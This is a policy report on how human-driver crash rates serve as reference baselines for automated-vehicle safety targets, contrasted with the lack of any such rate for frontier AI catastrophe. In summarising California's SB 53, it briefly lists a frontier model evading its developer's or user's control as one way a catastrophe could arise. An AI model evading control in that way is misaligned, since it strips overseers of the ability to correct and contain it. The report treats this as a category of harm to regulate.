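# Human Driver Baselines and the Missing Reference Rate for Frontier AI Catastrophe

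## What a reference rate does in a safety target

A safety target is a limit on how much harm a technology may cause. Regulators set such targets for aircraft and nuclear plants, and are now setting them for self-driving cars. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving under set conditions without human supervision. The target usually requires it to crash or kill less often than human drivers do over the same distance. This comparison is possible because people have driven for more than a century, and police forces, insurers and governments have counted the crashes.

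Governments and AI companies also want limits for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The harm that causes most concern is catastrophe, a single event with mass deaths or comparable damage, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone make. Analysts can compare an ADS with human drivers mile for mile, but no one has counted anything that could serve as a baseline for a frontier model's chance of causing a catastrophe.

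### Rates, exposure and the incumbent

A rate is the number of harmful events divided by the exposure, which is the amount of activity, such as miles driven for cars, flight hours for aircraft or reactor-years for nuclear plants. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that insurers fund, used crash reports that companies had sent to the federal government. Among the crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, the researchers found 89 involving vehicles from the robotaxi company Waymo, 50 involving its former rival Cruise and 10 involving Zoox. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not disclose their mileage. Cruise's 50 crashes would be a terrible record over a million miles but a very good one over a hundred million.

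An evaluator compares a new system against a reference rate, which is a measured frequency of harm per unit of exposure. In driving, this rate comes from human drivers, the incumbent that the new system replaces.

### The relative target

With those terms in place, the usual target for an ADS fits on one line:

R_new ≤ k × R_ref

The safety target requires R_new, the new system's rate of harm, to be at most k times R_ref, the reference rate. If k is 1, the new system may do no more harm per mile than the incumbent, and if k is 0.5, it may do at most half as much.

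Waymo's cars, for example, had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles with no driver, so R_new is about 1.3 crashes per million miles. IIHS put that at 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places, which implies an R_ref of roughly 4 per million. With k at 1, the limit is therefore about 4, and the cars pass easily. With k at 0.1, the limit drops to 0.4, and the same record fails by a factor of three.

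Regulators have picked several values of k. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules under which Europe approves automated vehicles. Two of them, a United Nations regulation and an EU one, treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". That amounts to k = 1 with a demanding R_ref, since many real drivers are neither competent nor careful. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, wanted at least some reduction in harm compared with human driving, which it called "a positive balance of risks". This requires k to be below 1, but the commission did not say by how much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a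 more general rule in European transport regulation, known by its French acronym GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art.

The choice of R_ref matters as much as the choice of k. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), a positive risk balance typically means a lower fatality rate than that of otherwise comparable human-driven vehicles, so the target depends largely on which vehicles count as comparable. A car that drives only in one city needs a reference rate from that city's kind of roads rather than a national average.

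### Tolerance and estimate

The right side of the inequality, k × R_ref, is a risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm over a given exposure that a decision-maker chooses to accept. The left side is a risk estimate, an evaluator's judgement of how much risk the system actually carries.

Levy and Perl (2026) base a certification scheme on this split in *Bounding the Black Box*. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, and engineers then test whether a given system stays under it. Levy and Perl insist that engineers cannot derive the acceptable probability from the system's behaviour and that the developer should not choose it. Their scheme covers systems such as automatic emergency braking, where engineers can sample thousands of failures. It does not extend to catastrophes, but the split does not depend on such sampling.

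A road sign can limit lorries on a bridge to ten tonnes, but without a weighbridge nearby there is no way to tell which lorries exceed the limit. The debate over automated cars had a similar problem early on. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), the researcher Nidhi Kalra pointed out that even after policymakers agree on a safety threshold, they still need a way to know that a particular car has reached it.

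The distinction matters more for frontier AI, because people often assume that if nobody knows how large the risk is, nobody can say how much risk is acceptable. This does not follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that releases a model and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone will acquire a biological weapon with the model's help. Any company that releases a capable model accepts some increase in risk, but most have not stated how much with any precision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers, and all twelve got less than 25% of the available marks for defining a risk tolerance. Missing accident data cannot fully explain this, since a company can state a limit before it can measure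 against it. Companies may also see little point in stating a limit that nobody can check. But as Stelling and colleagues note, a developer without an explicit tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders then struggle to scrutinise that tolerance.

### Three jobs for one number

In driving, the gap between tolerated and estimated risk rarely causes trouble, because the human crash rate helps determine both. The rate also has a third use, which people tend to notice only when no such rate exists.

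A reference rate first suggests a tolerable level of risk. Societies allow driving knowing how many people it kills each year. Levy and Perl make the same point about speed limits, which reflect an accident rate that society has implicitly accepted in exchange for mobility, even though not every driver who obeys them is safe. If the public tolerates a certain rate of death from human drivers, there is a strong case for also tolerating a machine that kills less often.

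This is suggestive but not proof, because nobody voted for the present number of road deaths, and people may put up with it only because they see no alternative. RAND also cites studies in which people show little tolerance for mistakes by machines, which would support a k well below 1. Even so, the human rate gives the debate a starting point. People who propose k = 0.1 and k = 1 disagree by a factor of ten, but they both know that k multiplies the human rate.

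The human baseline also supplies the unit and the data for measuring the new system. Software and human drivers travel the same streets and can have the same kinds of crash, so evaluators know to count crashes and divide by miles. For human drivers, IIHS had about 222 billion miles to draw on. More elaborate methods use the same kinds of data. For each type of traffic situation, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies the probability of a crash by the severity of its consequences and by the exposure to that situation, then adds up the results. This is possible only because traffic situations recur often enough for their frequency to be recorded.

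A reference rate also shows how much harm continues if the new system stays off the road. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, and deaths would have continued at about that rate whatever regulators decided about automated cars. At RAND, Kalra and her colleague David Groves modelled 500 possible futures to estimate how delay would affect road deaths. In one, cars 10% safer than the average human driver went on sale in 2020, improved to about 90% safer by 2035, and saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators held the cars back until 2040, when they were nearly perfect, and the cars saved 580,000 lives. Early introduction saved more lives over the long run in all 500 futures.

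The exact totals deserve little weight because they depend on assumptions about how fast the cars improve with practice and how fast people buy them. Kalra thought the right moment lay somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because a public backlash after a bad crash could stall the whole technology. The underlying argument is more reliable than the totals. The harm from keeping an ADS off the road and the risk from allowing it can both be measured in road deaths. The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving even said that introducing such systems may be ethically mandated where they can reduce existing harm.

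In driving, a single reference rate does all of these jobs, but they can be done separately. A regulator could borrow a tolerable level of risk from the nuclear industry without having any data on the system in front of it, and a developer could measure a model's abilities in detail without learning how much danger the public would accept. The third job is probably the hardest to do by other means. Holding back a frontier model has downsides, such as slower medical research or lost income, but the model would not replace anything that already causes catastrophes at a known rate.

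### What counts as a frontier model, and as a catastrophe

Any rate of harm requires a definition of the harm and of what causes it. Driving has workable definitions of both, but those for frontier AI are recent and still changing.

Definitions of frontier AI are based on either capability or the amount of computing used in training. Koessler and colleagues adopt a UK government definition based on capability, which covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, rejects any fixed computing threshold, and includes agents and robots built on the models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, uses a computing threshold instead. The act, reproduced in the AGORA archive's *California SB 53* (2025),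 covers foundation models, which learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks, if their training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

A computing threshold is easy to check but goes out of date quickly, and the act requires a state department to reconsider the definition every year from 2027. A definition based on ability keeps up with the technology but has a less clear boundary. Under either definition, the systems that count as "frontier models" will change within a few years, whereas human drivers change slowly enough that last year's crash rate helps predict next year's.

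For catastrophe, SB 53 provides an unusually concrete line. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: either more than 50 people die or are seriously hurt, or property losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must have done at least one of the following:

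- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes harm from information that was already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

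SB 53's threshold is lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests. An incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths would cross it. Legislators chose the number 50, and the text includes no calculation to support it. An earlier draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people. Still, the definition covers events that are large and, one hopes, very rare, unlike everyday driving harm. Road deaths in the United States mostly occur one or two at a time, tens of thousands of times a year, and that frequency makes a rate measurable.

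The act also specifies how bad an event must be without giving the probability that a tolerance needs, or the period or amount of use over which to measure it. Its nearest equivalent is the phrase "foreseeable and material." In terms of the inequality, California has described the event that R would count but has not set a value for k × R_ref.

### Four kinds of target

Comparison with an incumbent is only one way to fill in that blank. Safety targets come in four kinds that matter for frontier AI:

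- A relative target limits harm to some multiple of a reference rate, as in the inequality above.
- An absolute target states a fixed number with no incumbent in it, such as the US aviation limit that Koessler and colleagues cite, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.
- A hazard-based target limits a dangerous condition that comes before harm, and not the harm itself; the main example in AI is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to added safeguards or to holding the model back.
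- A model-based target limits a probability of harm that analysts calculate from a model of how the harm would come about, and not from a count of past harms.

AI developers mostly use the hazard-based kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that capability thresholds have become the most common type in biosafety.

The word "absolute" has different meanings in the literature. Nolte and colleagues use "absolute" safety to mean the complete absence of risk, which no engineer would promise. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) use "absolute risk" to mean the total risk from a model, as opposed to the risk it adds to some baseline.

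The four kinds of target can also overlap. The aviation limit is absolute in form, but a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years in the air to fly a billion hours, so no manufacturer can show by test flights that a new design complies. Manufacturers have to calculate the rate instead, which makes the target model-based in practice as well.

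## How the human driver baseline is measured

Analysts calculate the human crash rate by dividing the number of human crashes of a chosen severity by the distance people drove. To make the rate comparable with an automated car's, they limit both figures to driving that resembles the automated car's and adjust the crash count for unreported crashes. Nearly every step involves a choice, and some choices can more than double the baseline.

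### Deaths per mile

The simplest baseline counts deaths per mile driven. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, published its latest estimate in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026). About 16,750 people died on the roads from January to June, or 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025. The rate for all of 2025 was higher, at 1.10, because the death rate per mile is higher later in the year. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), the 2025 rate was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two.

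NHTSA takes the deaths from a national census of fatal crashes, which includes anyone inside or outside a vehicle who dies within 30 days of the crash. The Federal Highway Administration estimates the miles driven. Even the death count varies by source. For the first half of 2026, the National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* (2026) give 18,460 deaths and a rate of 1.12 per 100 million miles. Both organizations use about 1.64 trillion miles, so the gap of roughly 10% between their rates comes almost entirely from the deaths. The council checks its estimates against official mortality statistics, while NHTSA projects from its crash census.

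The rate also varies by state and year. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 0.47 in Minnesota and 1.60 in Mississippi. The national rate rose from 1.08 in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, then fell. A target tied to the current human rate would therefore have been more than a quarter looser in 2021 than in 2014, even if the technology had not changed.

### Which crashes to count

Traffic deaths occur about once per 100 million miles, which is too rare to be much help in judging the safety of a small fleet. IIHS found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance in the same areas, so the absence of deaths was weak evidence about whether Waymo was safer than human drivers.

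Analysts mostly use more frequent events: police-reported crashes, crashes with an injury, or crashes in which an airbag went off. Serious crashes are well recorded but scarce, and the more plentiful minor crashes are poorly recorded.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo's safety dashboard gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company's record shows how often its own vehicles crash, so the human figure has to count vehicles too. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the 1.9 figure would understate the human crash rate by more than 40%.

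### Matching vehicles, roads and places

A fair baseline leaves out driving that the automated car does not do, such as motorcycle riding. *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), by the US transport research group TRIP, gives a 2024 rate of 28 deaths per 100 million miles for motorcyclists and 0.78 for people in passenger cars. Motorcycles accounted for less than 1% of the miles but 16% of the deaths in 2025, so a baseline that includes them is too easy for a robotaxi to beat.

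Road type is fairly simple to adjust for. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the years IIHS studied, so its researchers removed freeway crashes and miles from the human figures.

Location is harder to match, and the choice of area can change the human rate a lot. For San Francisco, IIHS used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland, and got a human rate of 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) used San Francisco County alone in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* and got 5.86. The county matches Waymo's service area much better. IIHS chose the wider area because federal mileage figures already exist for it, whereas a county figure without freeways would have required extra assumptions. IIHS put Waymo's rate in the city at 1.56, which is 35% below the human rate for the urban area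 but would be 73% below the county's. The two human rates also differ in the years and vehicle types they cover, so geography doesn't explain the whole gap between them.

Waymo now also weights the human crash rate by district, according to how much its cars drive in each. Busy districts have more crashes per mile, so a citywide average would understate the human rate for a fleet that drives mostly downtown. Each adjustment requires data on both crashes and miles for the condition being matched. Waymo would like to adjust for time of day as well, because crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data are available only as annual averages.

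### Crashes that nobody reports

Many human drivers never tell the police about a crash. If u is the share of crashes that go unreported, N the number that police recorded and M the miles driven, the corrected baseline is

R_ref = N / ((1 − u) × M)

Kusano and colleagues take their values of u from an NHTSA study that combined police data, insurance claims and a telephone survey. The study estimated u at 32% for injury crashes, which multiplies the police count by about 1.5, and at 60% for crashes with only property damage, which multiplies it by 2.5. The second value is uncertain because Waymo cites the same study for 60% in one part of its dashboard and for 69.7% in another. The higher figure would make the multiplier 3.3.

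Automated fleets have the opposite problem. A federal order has required companies to report crashes since 2021, and until it was amended in June 2025, it covered almost any contact, however slight. IIHS gives the example of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The cars' sensors also pick up contacts that a human driver might not notice.

Analysts can deal with this mismatch by raising the human count or by removing minor incidents from the automated one. They can also avoid police records by fitting ordinary cars with cameras and sensors, but the results may be very different. Kusano and colleagues cite a study of human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco whose instrumented cars had 64.9 crashes per million miles. That is about six times the 10.49 in the corrected police data for the city, although both figures were supposed to include minor crashes. Kusano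 and colleagues concluded that they could not yet make a reliable comparison at that level of severity, and put more weight on injuries and police-reported crashes.

### The Insurance Institute's count

The IIHS researchers removed minor incidents from the automated-vehicle data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full paper behind the institute's July 2026 announcement, starts with 1,692 records that companies had filed for July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because General Motors owned Cruise and both companies filed a report on each Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, and two more whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, leaving 736.

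They then read the company's account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the side of the car. The answer was always yes if an airbag had gone off, and probably no if someone had complained of pain but then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered yes for 80 of the 736 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577, and kept the 159 yes and maybe cases (22%). These included Waymo's 89, and in 64 of those the car had no human driver.

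The result depends heavily on this filter. Of the 736 incidents, 372 involved driverless Waymo cars. Counting all 372 would have put Waymo's rate at 7.4 per million miles, far above the human rate, while counting only the 25 marked yes would have put it at 0.5. The researchers also counted the 39 maybes, which raised Waymo's rate and so favored human drivers in the comparison.

As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the federal files and found them for 68% of the crashes coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 16% of those coded "no". The percentages fall in the expected order, but the coding is clearly a rough guide to any single crash.

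For the human baseline, the researchers used state databases to count 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in the same four urban areas and years, and took the 222 billion miles from federal figures. The human data include vehicles other than passenger cars because the local mileage figures do not separate vehicle types, but passenger vehicles do more than 90% of urban driving.

| Urban area | Driverless Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
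|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. The Austin result means very little because with one crash instead of two, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human rate. The overall human rate weights each city by human miles rather than Waymo's, and Los Angeles supplied 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting by Waymo's miles lowers the baseline to about 3.8 and the reduction to 67%, so the mismatch makes little difference.

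Differences within each city are a bigger problem. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo's cars may simply drive more on slow streets, but Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by speed limit and could not adjust for it. They also found that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate. This somewhat overstates the robotaxis' advantage, because 31 of the 64 crashed cars had nobody inside to be hurt.

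This applies only to Waymo, since federal rules do not require the other companies to report their mileage. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require mileage reports by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They also consider their own method unsustainable, because three people cannot keep reading every crash report as fleets grow.

### What doubling the human count would do

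IIHS says that around half of all crashes go unreported. Using that figure directly in the formula, with u at 0.5, would raise the human rate from 4.06 to about 8.1. Waymo's rate of 1.28 would then be about 84% lower than the human rate, instead of 68%.

Doubling the human rate is a sensitivity check, a test of how far the answer moves when one assumption changes. It should not replace the published result, because the researchers had already dealt with under-reporting by removing the Waymo incidents that an ordinary driver would not have reported. Doubling the human rate as well corrects for under-reporting twice, since it compares all human crashes, reported or not, with only the more serious of Waymo's.

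A comparison that adds unreported human crashes should also restore Waymo's minor incidents. With all 372 included, Waymo's rate is 7.4 against 8.1 for human drivers, and the reduction shrinks to about 8%. This estimate isn't fair either, because many of the 372 were probably contacts that a human driver would never have mentioned in a survey. Waymo calculates that in 41% of the vehicle collisions it reports, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. The 68% estimate is more credible than the 84% or the 8% because it applies roughly the same reporting threshold to Waymo and human drivers.

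### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers generally take the opposite approach to IIHS and raise the human injury rate. In their first large comparison, covering 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% below the corrected human rate of 2.80. The reduction would have been 79% against the uncorrected human rate of 1.92.

The company's later peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles with no driver, up to January 2025. The researchers matched the human data to the same locations, road types and vehicle types, and divided crashes into eleven types. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployments, and with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers did. Collisions between vehicles at intersections contributed most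 to the overall reduction, with 96% fewer injury crashes of this type (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven types was significantly more frequent, although a study of this size could miss a moderate increase in one of the rarer types.

Waymo updates the comparison on its dashboard, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. The figures are for surface streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

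| Outcome | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction | Correction for unreported human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | None |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | None |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 32% unreported |

Without the correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The airbag comparison is less open to argument because it needs no correction and airbag deployment is a clear yes-or-no event. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty vehicles cannot explain that result.

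The human injury baseline rose from 2.80 in the first study to 3.77 on the dashboard, probably because of changes in where Waymo drives rather than more dangerous human driving. Waymo now does more of its driving in places with high crash rates, and it weights the baseline by district. The human injury rate on the dashboard is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the overall baseline changes with the share of driving in each city.

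Waymo supplies the mileage figures and does the analysis, and it has an obvious interest in the result. But it uses published government crash reports and makes the underlying data available for download, so outsiders can redo the calculation. The IIHS result, reached by a different method, points in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring. Waymo still gives no separate figure for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful one.

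### Comparing crash types without mileage

Researchers can learn something about the other companies without knowing their mileage. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examines what share of automated vehicle crashes each type of crash makes up. Calculating these shares requires only crash counts, so Jang could use reports from every company that files them.

The federal files yielded 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026. The human data, a national sample of police-reported crashes, ended in 2024, which left 828 incidents for the comparison, 576 of them with no driver on board. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified the crashes by type from the companies' descriptions. Jang used two filters to screen out minor incidents: one required an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, and the other applied a written version of the "reasonable person" test. Jang accepted a difference only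 if it appeared under both filters.

Two types of crash made up a reliably smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

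The finding on turns is the less certain of the two. The model's crash types agreed with the coded fields in the federal files 74% of the time, and those fields cannot confirm whether a vehicle turned across another's path. Jang calculates that the model would have had to miss more than half of such crashes for error alone to explain the difference, assuming it never put other crashes in that category. That seems unlikely, but the data do not rule it out.

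Jang also found problems in the federal data that affect other studies. Companies often tow an automated car because it cannot resume driving by itself, even when the damage is slight. Counting every tow as a sign of severity made backing crashes appear to be about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. The excess disappeared when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle. Empty cars also distort the injury figures. People were hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driver ones, and Jang attributes about 42% of that gap to cars with nobody inside.

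None of this shows whether automated vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has twenty, with one single-vehicle crash in each case. Single-vehicle crashes would make up 25% of the human total and only 5% of the fleet's, even though their rate per mile is the same and the fleet crashes five times as often overall. Without mileage data, a reader could not tell this fleet from a safer one. Jang's sample is also less broad than it sounds, since Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless incidents.

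### Which human drivers to use

The IIHS and Waymo rates cover people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues consider it equally legitimate to ask how well a person could drive, which is closer to the "competently and carefully driven" vehicle in the European rules. A crash rate for sober, attentive drivers would require a count of their miles as well as their crashes, and there is no good record of those miles.

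In its own testing, Waymo uses an imaginary driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard, but it says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a comparable crash rate for such a driver. A study of insurance claims over about 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, found that Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Limiting the baseline to newer cars therefore made little difference, though that baseline can still include drunk drivers.

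Analysts therefore construct the human baseline within the limits of the available records. Better records would narrow the disputes over unreported crashes and city boundaries, but they would not settle whether a machine should have to beat the average driver or a sober and careful one, which is a choice about how much safety to demand.

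## How a driving target is set and tested against the baseline

British law and the new United Nations rules on automated driving both set the standard at a careful driver rather than an average one, although nobody has measured how often careful drivers crash.

### The careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer with the vehicles than without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, contains ten draft principles. It sets the standard at the minimum the act allows, equivalence with a careful and competent driver.

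The department considers this standard harder to meet than the average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted, or capable but careless. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence still thought it too low for a machine. The department rejected a higher standard because nobody had offered a way to define or measure one. It also feared that a standard stricter than the UN rules would delay vehicles that it expects to make the roads safer.

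In Britain, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three other candidates: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. In 2022 the commissions recommended that the law leave the choice to ministers.

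"Careful and competent" describes conduct but does not specify a crash rate. Suppose a country has 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, and drunk or distracted drivers cause a third of them. If those drivers cover 5% of the miles, the rate for everyone else is 0.84. If they cover 20%, it is 1.0. Because there is no record of how many miles careful drivers cover, an analyst cannot tell which figure is right.

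The department therefore wants to test behaviour. Its principles include obeying traffic law, keeping control of the vehicle, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and driving predictably. Members of the public in six workshops also described careful driving by what a driver does, and seldom by crash statistics. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific benchmark, which is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

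The department assumes that if the vehicles behave like careful drivers, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. That assumption is reasonable for people, since an examiner can assume that a candidate who handles a busy junction well will also recognise a child in fancy dress. But software might pass every test and still fail in a situation that no person would find difficult.

One respondent and one workshop participant suggested a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department declined because British trials are too small to give statistically significant results and crash records from some police forces are unreliable. Collision figures also arrive too late, since the minister has to decide on a vehicle before it has a record. Under the tenth principle, a company that compares its vehicles with human drivers should use data on British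 drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

The UN rules use nearly the same phrase. In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulation adopted two texts with the same technical requirements under two different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which passed on 24 June by consensus of twelve voting parties, including China, the EU and the United States, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Each government decides whether to bring it into national law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had predicted that the rules would take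 effect in about a month.

Regulation No. 185 requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The law firm Sidley Austin found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft of the companion text (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The rules on driving are general, for instance that the system's behaviour "shall not cause a collision". In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance (listed by GlobalAutoRegs) under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the careful-driver standard. One could model an imaginary reference driver and another could use a list of behaviours, so two vehicles might meet the same standard in ways that nobody can compare. The consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) told the US regulator that an automated system should face "demonstrable, enforceable standards" as a driver.

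### Objections to a net comparison

Even an exact human crash rate might be the wrong target. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and William Widen of the University of Miami's law school accept that an automated vehicle should cause less harm overall than human drivers do, but deny that this is enough to make it acceptable. Their objections concern both measurement and what the public will tolerate.

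Koopman and Widen stress that a comparison with human drivers depends heavily on matching vehicles and roads. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. That gap is as large as the safety improvement some people demand from automated vehicles. Koopman and Widen cite a study in which people found a vehicle tolerable if it was four to five times as safe as a human driver, and broadly acceptable if it was a hundred times as safe.

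They also describe a "risk subsidy", in which better equipment hides worse driving. Suppose the existing fleet has 10 deaths per billion miles, and a new model with automatic emergency braking has 7 when a person drives it and 9 when the computer does. The computer's death rate is 10% lower than the fleet's, yet switching it on makes that car more dangerous. This seems to matter little for Waymo, since limiting the insurance comparison to newer cars barely reduced its advantage, but it could matter a lot for a company with a smaller advantage over human drivers.

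Even with perfect data, a net figure can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Under Britain's sixth draft principle, vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group. So far Waymo's record shows no such transfer to the most exposed road users. Waymo (2026) reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. Smaller groups, such as road workers and fire crews, could still be worse off without changing these figures much.

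Negligence is another problem. A court that tries a driver for running a red light and killing someone doesn't subtract the lives the driver saved elsewhere. Koopman and Widen want manufacturers to face the same standard. They also want companies to count crashes that were legally someone else's fault, because a robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver without ever being legally at fault.

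Their point about shared failures matters most for the statistics. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a bad update or a power cut that darkens the traffic lights could cause many serious crashes on one day. Human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately. The average crash rate over past miles is therefore a less reliable guide to next month's rate for a robotaxi fleet than for a city's human drivers.

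### The European Union's number

The EU does have a numerical criterion for deaths. Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires each manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria. A footnote in the European Commission's 2022 text gives an "indicative" figure that a manufacturer could consider when it brings a vehicle to market: 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the vehicle creates no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

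Human death rates are usually per mile, so comparing them with this figure requires a speed. Take 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a round number within the range of recent US rates, and an average speed of 30 mph:

1.2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile × 30 miles per hour = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

The EU figure is about 28% of this, so k in the earlier inequality is about 0.28. The automated vehicle is allowed to cause a little over a quarter of the deaths that American drivers cause in the same time.

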